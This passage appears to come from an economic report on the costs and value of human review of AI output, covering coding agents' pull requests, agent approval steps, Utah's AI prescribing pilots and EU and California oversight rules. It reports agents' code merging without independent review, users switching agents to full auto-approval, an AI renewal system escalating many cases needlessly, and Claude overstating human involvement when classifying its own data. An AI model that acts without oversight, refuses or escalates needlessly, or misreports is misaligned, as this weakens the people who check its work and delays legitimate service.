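The company would have needed about nine more reviews a month for each active developer to bring human review back to 89% of pull requests. Assuming half an hour each, these reviews would take 4.7 hours, or 3% of a 160-hour month. At $75 an hour, they would cost about $350, less than half of the $856 per developer the company spent each month on Claude Code alone. A careful half-hour review of every pull request would take 22 hours per developer, or 14% of the month.

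These are rough figures, but even 14% is much smaller than the 46% gain in output from AI. The company could have done far more review and still produced more than it did before AI. But a rival that skipped the extra review would have produced even more. The company's own target also discouraged review, because it counted merged pull requests, and time spent carefully reading a colleague's code added nothing to the reviewer's own count.

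### Where the extra code goes

If review were the main limit on output, gains from AI would shrink mostly when a colleague has to approve the work. Demirer and colleagues measured gains at several stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant code-hosting site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

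Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to "human bottlenecks" and give code review as an example, but they didn't measure review separately. Their results for two kinds of tool help narrow down the role of review. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while interactive agents write and edit code under the developer's supervision.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
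|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 66% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

A colleague normally reviews the code only after the pull request is open. With autocomplete, almost all of the gain had disappeared by then, so review can't have caused the loss. With interactive agents, the gain fell from 109% to 66% before the pull request and from 66% to 20% afterwards. Even if review caused all of the later drop, it would explain little more than half of the gap between commits and releases. Its share could be larger if developers hold back pull requests because they expect a long wait for review.

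The true share is probably much smaller. If merge rates on GitHub fell as they did at the company He and colleagues studied, a 66% increase in pull requests opened would become a 55% increase in pull requests merged. Lost merges would then account for about an eighth of the gap between commits and releases. Public projects may reject more than a company does, but releases can lag for many other reasons. A team that releases monthly can put twice as many changes into each version without releasing more often. Someone also has to decide what to build and test whether it works. The release figures also cover a smaller group than the other rows, because they include only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool.

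Demirer and colleagues also estimate *σ*, which measures how easily more of one input in the weak-link formula makes up for less of another. Their estimate is low, at 0.25. Combined with their other estimates, it implies that unlimited output at one stage would raise output at the next by at most 59% if people there worked no faster. But they derived *σ* from autocomplete, where most of the gain in lines written is lost before files are finished, so it is evidence of human limits in programming generally rather than of a limit set by code review.

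Some of the shortfall lies outside software teams. The number of new iPhone apps per month at least doubled, from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months stayed flat, and faster code review would not have increased it.

### Agents' pull requests on public projects

On public projects, agents' pull requests are usually merged faster than people's. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined 2,860 projects that received both kinds. In May 2025, the median time to merge was about 20 minutes for agents' pull requests and five hours for people's. By early 2026, it had risen to two to three hours for agents' and eight hours for people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds that agents' work merges faster, but the difference is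 negligible by its statistical measure.

A fast merge often means that nobody else looked at the code. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 58% of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Harder changes probably attract more comments, and some comments come from bots, so the two-hour difference only roughly indicates how much delay review adds.

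Much of that delay may be avoidable. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a randomised trial at Microsoft in which automatic reminders about overdue pull requests cut the time to resolve them by 60%. Most of the saved time must have been idle waiting, since reminders don't make anyone read faster. A firm worried about latency could try reminders before removing the reviewer.

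**Are people checking less?**

Public projects seem to have moved toward more human review of agents' code, the opposite of the company in He and colleagues' study. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's own code. This may be partly because volunteers who maintain public projects have no output target to meet.

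The person who reviews an agent's code is often the person who started the agent. In the average project, that person was the only one involved in 40% of agents' merged pull requests, while the author was the only person involved in 22% of human-written ones. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether the person who started the agent counts as the code's author or as an independent reviewer. Either way, their review is a weaker check than a colleague's, because they asked for the change and already want it to succeed.

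Individual reviewers may also be growing less careful. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which found that the same reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings can be true if more projects require a review while each reviewer puts less effort into it.

**Rejected and abandoned work**

Projects accept a smaller share of pull requests from agents than from people, but they merge the accepted ones quickly. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises several studies with this result, including one that compared pull requests made with Claude Code with human-written ones from the same authors and projects. In another study it describes, researchers read rejected pull requests and found that most had failed tests, duplicated other work or been abandoned by reviewers. The abandoned ones are the clearest sign of the third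 result in the worked example, where a shortage of reviewers leads to fewer merges.

Acceptance rates reflect the project as much as the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether a request was merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software run faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. In the projects with the highest acceptance rates, 97% of the merged fixes from OpenAI's Codex had no third-party review. A high acceptance rate can therefore result from good code or from a lack of review.

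### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can assist a human reviewer by pointing out likely bugs, or replace one by approving the change itself. The company in He and colleagues' study used AI reviewers in both ways, and began to approve some pull requests automatically late in the study period.

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 public projects as they moved from human to AI-assisted review. In projects that gradually adopted AI reviewers or quickly adopted AI agents, reviews started by an agent reached a decision faster than purely human ones. Review quality did not improve, and most combinations of people and AI showed more warning signs than people alone. These signs include very large changes and reliance on the same reviewer, so they measure how teams review, not how many bugs they miss. Agents also tended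 to review larger changes, which makes them look worse on this measure.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that programmers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers'. At those rates, a programmer would have to read about six AI suggestions to find one worth using, but fewer than two from a person. Sorting through the AI suggestions moves some of the work from the reviewer back to the programmer, though a programmer can often dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds.

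*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is now redundant and no longer worthwhile for routine changes. It predicts that requiring people to review everything agents write won't last, because reviewers become the bottleneck while their approval gives false assurance. The results from He et al. fit that prediction well. They are much weaker support for the claim that human review is redundant, because a stable rate of reverted changes is little evidence about bugs that surface months later, and because people still looked at two-thirds of the company's pull requests. A stronger test would randomly assign similar changes to AI review alone or AI review plus a person, then count failures over the following year.

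## Approval steps for agents in business and medicine

A software team can usually undo a bad change after merging it, but an agent's refund or prescription is harder to reverse once the customer has the money or the patient has the drug. A firm that wants a person to check such an agent therefore has to choose carefully which step should wait for approval.

### Where the approval goes

Suppose a customer complains that a $40 jacket arrived torn. An AI agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, pays the refund and emails the customer. The first three steps change nothing outside the firm, so requiring approval for them would prevent little harm. The approval step belongs just before the payment, when the reviewer can see what the agent found and can still stop the refund.

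| Action | Last easy moment to stop it | What the firm can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Before the money leaves | Ask the customer to return it |
| Payment to a supplier | Before the payment date | Ask the supplier to return it, which a fraudster won't do |
| Message to a customer | Before sending | Send a correction, though the customer may hold the firm to a promise |
| Prescription | Before the pharmacy hands over the drug | Tell the patient to stop taking it |

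A mistake costs the firm only what it can't recover. An approval therefore pays for itself if

*e* × *s* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *w*

where *e* is the chance that the agent is wrong, *s* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, *L* is the amount at stake, *r* is the share the firm could recover later anyway, and *w* is the cost of the check. A two-minute check at $40 an hour costs $1.33. If 2% of refunds are wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of those and the firm can recover nothing later, the check is worth making on refunds above about $83. If the firm can recover half of the money later, the threshold doubles to $167.

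### How often a person is involved

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for agents in many lines of work. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions, such as looking up a record or sending an email) from software its customers had built on its models. Anthropic's model Claude read each call in context and judged whether a person was involved and whether anyone could reverse the action.

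By Claude's judgement, 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible.

The 73% includes actions where a person was only steering the conversation, so it isn't the share that waited for approval. When Anthropic checked Claude's work by hand, it also found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, though it couldn't see any checks that customers made later in their own systems.

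People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom.

Because only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, firms may be able to keep approvals without using much human time. If an agent takes 50 actions per job and a person approves only the irreversible ones, the agent requests approval about once every two and a half jobs. Reading a full explanation takes 33 seconds, so review averages 13 seconds per job, compared with 400 seconds for quick clicks on all 50 actions.

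But software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Long coding jobs with many small file edits are also counted many times. In the jacket example, two of the five steps (40%) are hard to reverse. A firm with a refund agent should expect a share closer to 40% than to 0.8%.

**How users change with experience**

Anthropic could follow users over time only in its coding agent, Claude Code, which then still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

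Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do it by watching and stepping in instead of approving actions before they run. That is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who interrupt for these reasons are paying attention to the work, but they might still miss a dangerous command, as most of the 1,053 testers did.

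Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent would succeed more often and need less help, so these figures don't show that fewer interventions improve results.

### Much less evidence than in coding

There is much less evidence for agents in customer service, payments or claims handling than for coding agents. The experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues timed approvals in everyday and office tasks, but their volunteers handled made-up requests. A firm therefore can't tell from the results how many refunds it would complete, or get wrong, if it removed its approvals.

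Companies that sell approval software publish figures on how long approvals take, often without explaining how they measured the times. Those figures are too weak to support an estimate.

Anthropic also warns that programmers' habits may not carry over to other work. A programmer can test code by running it, but checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. Medicine has a public experiment in removing human checks.

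### Utah's schedule for AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health begin issuing initial prescriptions for acne. Adult patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments and doesn't cover severe acne. These limits stay in place as physicians' role shrinks.

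ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages. The table adds the labour they would require, assuming that each review takes three minutes, a physician costs $150 an hour, each patient gets one prescription and the second stage ends with the 500th patient overall.

| Patients | What physicians do | Review share | Physician time per prescription | Cost per prescription |
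|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 100% | 6 minutes | $15.00 |
| 101 to 500 | One reviews each case afterwards | 100% | 3 minutes | $7.50 |
| After 500 | One reviews a 10% sample each month | 10% | 18 seconds | $0.75 |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a slightly different schedule, with one physician approving each of the first 100 prescriptions, daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. With a single physician, the first stage would cost $7.50 per prescription, the same as the second. The second stage would still be faster for patients, who would no longer have to wait for a physician.

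In the last stage, a physician also reviews every case with an escalation or a side effect. If that applies to 5% of cases, physicians review 14.5% of all cases, at an average cost of about $1.09 per case. The app's introductory price is $4.99 a month, so the first stage's double approval would cost three months of a patient's fees, and the last stage about a fifth of one month's fee. At that price, Nolla Health could hardly afford to keep the first stage permanently.

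**The cost of starting slowly**

The first 500 patients would require 600 reviews, which would take physicians 30 hours and cost $4,500, a small amount for a company. The limit on patient numbers could cost more. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the app can treat at most 500 people in its first 12 weeks. If 200 people a week wanted treatment, 1,900 would have to wait or go elsewhere, which would delay or lose the company about $9,500 in first-month fees alone.

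Waiting for an approval probably drives few patients away at present. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that new patients in the state may wait weeks or months for an ordinary appointment. Even if physicians took a day to approve a prescription from the app, it would still be much faster. The delay would start to matter if a rival offered the same treatment without the wait.

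To move to the next stage, Nolla Health needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These tests are fairly weak with so few patients. If the treatment seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the first 100 were seriously harmed. The real rate is presumably far lower for acne creams, which a patient can stop using, and the company says it chose acne partly because the risk is low.

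The agreement test can also fail a good system. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would still have about a one in five chance of falling below 95% in a sample of 100.

### What physicians found in renewals

Utah's older pilot has already produced some results. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI either recommends the renewal or *escalates* the request to a physician, who decides. In the first phase, physicians also check every renewal it recommends.

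Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report results from the pilot's first five months as percentages. The table converts them to cases per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
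| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was right | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

When the first physician hesitated, a second one agreed with the AI about two-thirds of the time, for 43 patients. If the first physician's decision had been final, those patients would have waited for a lab result or other information that the second physician thought unnecessary. Under the three-minute assumption, the checks, including second opinions, cost about $270 for each renewal that neither physician accepted.

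Those 22 renewals may not have been dangerous. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months, and Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. But the sample is small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review. The state also said it did not yet have robust evidence of the pilot's benefits.

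Whether Doctronic's AI would pass the acne pilot's 95% test depends on how agreement is defined. Its score is 91% if only the first physician's opinion counts and 97% if either physician's approval is enough.

**Why the review share won't fall to 10%**

Doctronic's physicians will eventually check only a sample of renewals, though accounts of the schedule differ. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes advance checks on the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then checks on a random sample of about 10%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time checks for the first 250 patients and later checks for the next 1,000.

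On either schedule, a physician still has to review the escalated requests. If the AI keeps escalating 28% of requests and physicians sample a tenth of the rest, they would review about 35% of all requests. At three minutes per review, that would cost an average of $2.64 per request, while Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. Reviewing every request would cost $7.50 per request. If the AI stopped making the escalations that physicians called overly cautious, the share reviewed would fall to about 27%. To cut it much further, Doctronic would have to let the AI decide cases that its own physicians think need human review.

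**What the approval replaces**

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that clinicians often approve ordinary prescription renewals from a queue, with limited review of recent tests or changes in the patient's health, although national data on this are scarce. If so, letting the AI renew prescriptions without a clinician removes less protection than it seems to. But in April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh look at doses, side effects and drug interactions.

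The state's proposed changes are meant to make mistakes smaller and easier to correct. In a memorandum, the state recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding before each refill and send any worrying answer to a physician. The first refill would last only 30 days, so that a wrong decision couldn't continue for long without another check, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days.

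The state also wants the companies to be liable for their mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the memorandum proposed deleting that clause. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from limiting its liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output.

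## Official estimates of what legally required human review costs

Utah's agreements cover two companies, but other laws require human review across whole industries. Officials usually estimate what such laws will cost before adopting them, and the EU and California have published their estimates. These mostly count the cost of preparing for human review, such as training, software and notices, and include little or nothing for the hours people would spend reviewing individual decisions.

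### What the laws require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, but the word "solely" matters most for a firm's costs, because the article doesn't apply if a person genuinely makes the decision. American states have since adapted this wording for their own laws, according to *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025).

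Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, even if a person makes the final decision. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, reverse or ignore its output, and stop it. The oversight only has to match the risk, so nobody has to check every decision.

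Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a camera feed, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties and gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

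California's rules, finalised in September 2025, apply when a business uses software, without human involvement, to grant or deny someone a loan, housing, education, work or healthcare. From 1 January 2027, the business must tell people about the software in advance, explain on request how it reached a decision, and let them opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to change the decision.

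Under these laws, a person might have to review none of the decisions, all of them, or any number in between. Any cost estimate therefore depends heavily on the number assumed.

### The EU's €7,764

The European Commission commissioned its main cost estimate before the EU adopted the AI Act. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of human oversight at €7,764 a year for an average AI system worth €170,000, or about 4.6% of the system's value.

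| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A tenth of an experienced data scientist's time | €6,400 |
| Administration | 27 hours at €32 an hour | €864 |
| Software | Extra purchases | €500 |

The 27 hours consist of ten for hiring, nine for software upgrades and eight for training.

Renda and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how many existing systems lacked proper oversight, what kind of oversight would count, or whether firms would have to redesign their systems. The same €7,764 had to cover all the forms of oversight they considered, which ranged from blocking approvals, where a person approves each decision before it takes effect, to preset limits, such as one that stops a driverless car from operating in poor visibility.

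The figure is most believable for light monitoring with a stop switch. At €32 an hour, €6,400 pays for 200 hours a year, or about 48 minutes per working day. That may be enough time to read the logs and look into odd results, but not to ensure that somebody is watching when a system suddenly fails. Someone monitoring for 48 minutes a day would probably have missed Knight Capital's accident.

The figure doesn't work for the review of individual decisions, because it is the same whether a system makes a thousand decisions a year or a million. With a million decisions, 200 hours allows about 0.7 seconds for each. A fixed yearly amount makes sense for the automatic checks on American brokers' orders, since nobody looks at each order, but not for a process in which somebody reviews each decision.

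The estimates also omit the costs of delay and lost business. In the Commission's public consultation, some respondents warned that human oversight could do harm where speed matters, as in high-frequency trading, and that people might make an accurate system less accurate. Renda and colleagues report these objections but don't estimate the costs involved.

The wage of €32 an hour may also be too low. Most experts at a workshop held for the study thought AI specialists earn more. That matters less for ordinary reviewers, who don't need to be data scientists.

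### The same estimate for a million decisions

The missing cost is easy to add:

yearly reviewer pay = decisions × review share × hours per review × hourly wage

The table applies this to a system that makes one million decisions a year, at the study's rate of €32 an hour. The two-minute check comes from the refund example, and the half-hour review is about as long as a loan officer's meeting in Zhejiang.

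| Review share | Two-minute check | Half-hour review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €10,700 | €160,000 |
| 10% | €107,000 | €1.6 million |
| 100% | €1.07 million | €16 million |

If a person spends two minutes on each of a tenth of the decisions, reviewers' pay comes to 63% of the system's value and nearly 14 times the official estimate of €7,764 for all human oversight. The firm would still need most of that €7,764 for training and monitoring. The staff budget in the official estimate would pay for 6,000 two-minute checks, enough to cover 0.6% of the decisions.

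For a small system, the error is in the opposite direction. Checking a tenth of 1,000 decisions would cost only €107 a year in reviewers' time, so fixed costs would make up nearly all of the total.

Article 14 requires approval of each item only for biometric matches, which two people must confirm. If each person takes a minute, confirming a match costs €1.07. The €6,400 then covers 6,000 matches a year, or about 16 a day, and a busy system could easily produce more.

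The table still leaves out delay. Checking a tenth of a million decisions for two minutes each takes about 3,300 hours a year, which two full-time reviewers could handle. But if the system runs day and night and both reviewers work the same 40-hour week, no one is available to review cases about three-quarters of the time. A case that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday. If 1% of the 100,000 people whose cases go to review gave up, and each was worth €50 to the firm, the firm would lose another €50,000 a year, more than six times the official estimate. The 1% and the €50 are invented, but a firm could measure both.

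The study's method also does not show how the cost will change as AI gets cheaper. To estimate the total for Europe, Renda and colleagues divided all spending on AI by €170,000 and assigned the same cost to each resulting unit. If prices fall and a firm can make ten times as many decisions on the same budget, the official estimate stays the same, but the cost of reviewing a fixed share of the decisions rises tenfold.

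### The dispute over €31 billion

The public argument about the study concerned its totals, which cover five requirements, including human oversight. Renda and colleagues estimated that the five together cost €29,277 a year per system, or about 17% of the system's value. Human oversight accounts for roughly a quarter of that cost.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study to predict that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Mueller adds in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a small firm with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000, or about 40% of its profits.

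CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, replied that the Center had misused its numbers. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17% is an upper bound. The figure applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and only to firms that don't already meet any of the requirements. The Center had apparently applied it to all spending on AI.

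CEPS also objected to the €400,000 figure. Its study had estimated that setting up a complete quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center had probably added the €330,000 and the €71,400. A firm that already has such a system would pay much less. None of these amounts includes human review.

CEPS is right about the main point, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to every use of AI. If 10% of spending is high-risk, the Center's €31 billion falls to about €3.1 billion, of which human oversight would be roughly €0.8 billion over five years. But the 10% is an assumption, and Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, pointed to the study's own admission that the real share is unknown. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, which would put the cost of human oversight between €0.4 billion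 and €1.2 billion.

Both sides accepted the same cost per system and disagreed about what share of AI systems the law would cover. If many high-risk systems need people to check individual decisions, both totals underestimate the cost of oversight. A lender whose credit model is covered also pays the full cost for that model whether the law covers 5% of AI systems or all of them.

### California priced the software developers

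California's first estimate covered a broader draft of the rules. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) assumed that a software developer would need four to six hours a day for 60 working days to get a business ready for the rules on automated decisions. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year.

Behnke and colleagues couldn't say how many businesses the rules would affect, so they averaged three scenarios, in which the rules covered a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses subject to the state's privacy law. The estimated total cost was $835 million in the first year and between $125 million and $250 million in each later year.

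The developers would spend their time on notices, opt-out forms and systems for answering requests. The estimate has no separate line for the people who would hear appeals or decide the cases of customers who opted out. For example, the draft required a business that relied on the appeal exception to tell rejected customers how to appeal. Behnke and colleagues counted the work of updating the notification system, but not the time of the reviewer who would read the appeal.

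The omitted cost could be large. A business that hears 1,000 appeals a year and spends half an hour on each, at $40 an hour, would pay $20,000 every year, which is almost as much as the low estimate for the whole first year.

The official estimates also put no dollar value on the benefits of human review. The state's privacy agency expects the full package of rules, which also requires cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, to bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years. All of that comes from a reduction in cybercrime, which the agency credits entirely to the audits and risk assessments. It expects the rules on automated decisions to reduce discrimination and give people more control over their data, but it doesn't estimate what either is worth. Readers therefore can't tell from the official figures whether human review is worth its cost, because the figures leave out most of the reviewers'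 pay and all of the losses that reviewers prevent.

Business groups criticized the estimate from the opposite direction. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo for the California Chamber of Commerce, Genest and Williams (2024) predicted a "substantial net loss" for businesses, consumers and governments. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay, and this argument was mostly about the package as a whole.

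### A narrower final rule

The draft had covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The rules might then have applied to a loan officer who relied heavily on a credit score. The final version covers only software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to focus on higher-risk uses and make the rules simpler to follow. The agency also removed decisions about insurance and criminal justice from the rules, along with the use of personal data to train AI.

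The agency now expects the rules on automated decisions to cover 5,233 businesses, a tenth of those subject to the privacy law. That is 83% below the average of the three earlier scenarios, which was about 30,500. The agency bases the new estimate on its own knowledge of how businesses use such software, not on a survey.

The expected cost is now $447.7 million over ten years, about 9% of the $4.8 billion for the whole package. If the first-year cost per business is unchanged, the first-year total would fall from $835 million to about $143 million, so nearly all of the saving seems to come from covering fewer businesses. In 2024, the agency had rejected a less strict alternative that would have cut the first-year cost by only about a fifth, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*.

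The agency also removed the requirement to notify people after a decision goes against them, which may reduce the amount of human review. People will have to learn about their rights from the notice they received before the decision, and presumably fewer will appeal without a reminder when they are refused.

The California Privacy Protection Agency accepts that the package as a whole will affect competition. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* warns that the package "may divert some business to out-of-state alternatives", but the agency expects the loss of revenue to be small. The agency doesn't say how much of the loss would come from the rules on automated decisions. Rivals covered by the same rules would face similar costs.

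### What a business saves by letting a person decide

A business can avoid California's rules on automated decisions by having a person make the decisions. It can then compare the reviewers' pay with the cost of complying. By the agency's figures, compliance costs an average of about $8,600 a year for each business covered ($447.7 million over ten years, divided among 5,233 businesses).

A hypothetical lender decides 10,000 applications a year, and each human review takes half an hour and costs $20. In one scenario, 2% of applicants opt out of an automated decision; in another, the lender refuses 3,000 applicants and a tenth of them appeal.

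| Lender's choice | Human reviews | Reviewer pay | Compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every application | 10,000 | $200,000 | none | $200,000 |
| Software decides, applicants can opt out | 200 | $4,000 | $8,600 | $12,600 |
| Software decides, applicants can appeal | 300 | $6,000 | $8,600 | $14,600 |

Avoiding the rules saves this lender 86 cents per application, a small part of the $20 that a review costs. If officers add 0.2% of the amount lent, as in Zhejiang, the review pays for itself on loans above $10,000. The 86 cents lowers that threshold to about $9,600, so the rules would change the decision only for a lender that was already close to keeping its officers.

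Compliance costs matter more to a business that makes few decisions. At $20 a review, $8,600 pays for human review of 430 decisions a year. A landlord that chooses 200 tenants a year would spend less on having somebody read the applications than on complying with the rules. California's rules may therefore keep people involved in decisions that a firm makes a few hundred times a year, but do little to keep them involved in mass lending. These thresholds are rough, because a business that makes few decisions may also have below-average compliance costs.

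At the same hourly wage, $8,600 would pay for about 6,450 reviews if each took two minutes, or nearly 97,000 if each were an eight-second click. A business that makes tens of thousands of decisions therefore has a reason to hire someone to click "approve" and describe the result as a human decision.

The rules set three conditions to prevent this. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Francis and Gluck call this a relatively high bar and think that firms using automated credit scores or hiring tools with little human oversight may not meet it. An eight-second click surely wouldn't meet it, but the conditions set no minimum time, and the bankers in the German savings-bank experiment rated each loan in about a minute. Whether a minute is enough will probably depend on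 what the reviewer can show they looked at.

One commenter asked the California Privacy Protection Agency how it would judge human involvement at businesses with few staff. The agency replied that its definition wasn't too broad because it covered only decisions without human involvement. A small business that wants to rely on its reviewers will have to work out for itself how much they must do.

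Employers have less to gain from adding a reviewer. An employer can avoid the privacy agency's notice and opt-out requirements by having a manager decide, but California's Civil Rights Council has separate rules against discrimination by automated systems at work. According to Francis and Gluck, these rules apply even when a person makes the final decision, as long as the system influenced it.

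## Sending only some cases to a human

Apart from the double check on biometric matches, the EU and California let firms have people review only some of a machine's decisions. This is the main way to make review cheaper. A firm can select cases at random, by the machine's confidence, or by the size and reversibility of the action.

### When a case is worth referring

A firm should refer a case to a person when the expected prevented loss exceeds the combined cost of labour, delay and false vetoes:

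*e* × *s* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *w* + *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *G*

This rule extends the refund formula, in which *e* is the chance of an error, *s* the share of errors caught, *L* the amount at stake, *r* the share recoverable later and *w* the cost of the check. It adds *d*, the cost of delay; *f*, the chance that the reviewer blocks a good item; and *G*, the firm's loss when that happens. The table applies the rule to two invented actions by an AI agent.

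| | $30 credit to a customer's account | $20,000 payment to a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 80% | 80% |
| Share recoverable later | 80% | none |
| **Expected prevented loss** | **$0.24** | **$80.00** |
| Labour | $1.33 (2 minutes) | $10.00 (15 minutes) |
| Delay | $0.10 | $5.00 |
| False vetoes (2% of good items) | $0.19 (at $10 each) | $3.98 (at $200 each) |
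| **Total cost of review** | **$1.62** | **$18.98** |
| Refer if the chance of error is above | 33% | 0.12% |

Only the payment is worth checking, even though the agent is ten times less likely to be wrong about it. The firm could skip that check only if it knew the agent was right at least 99.88% of the time. Few confidence scores are that reliable, so it is simpler to refer every payment of that size to a human.

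If reviewers never make mistakes and delay costs nothing, the machine should refer a case whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error). *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimizes expected cost if the machine estimates its own accuracy correctly. For example, if an error costs four times as much as a review, the machine should refer any case it is less than 75% sure of.

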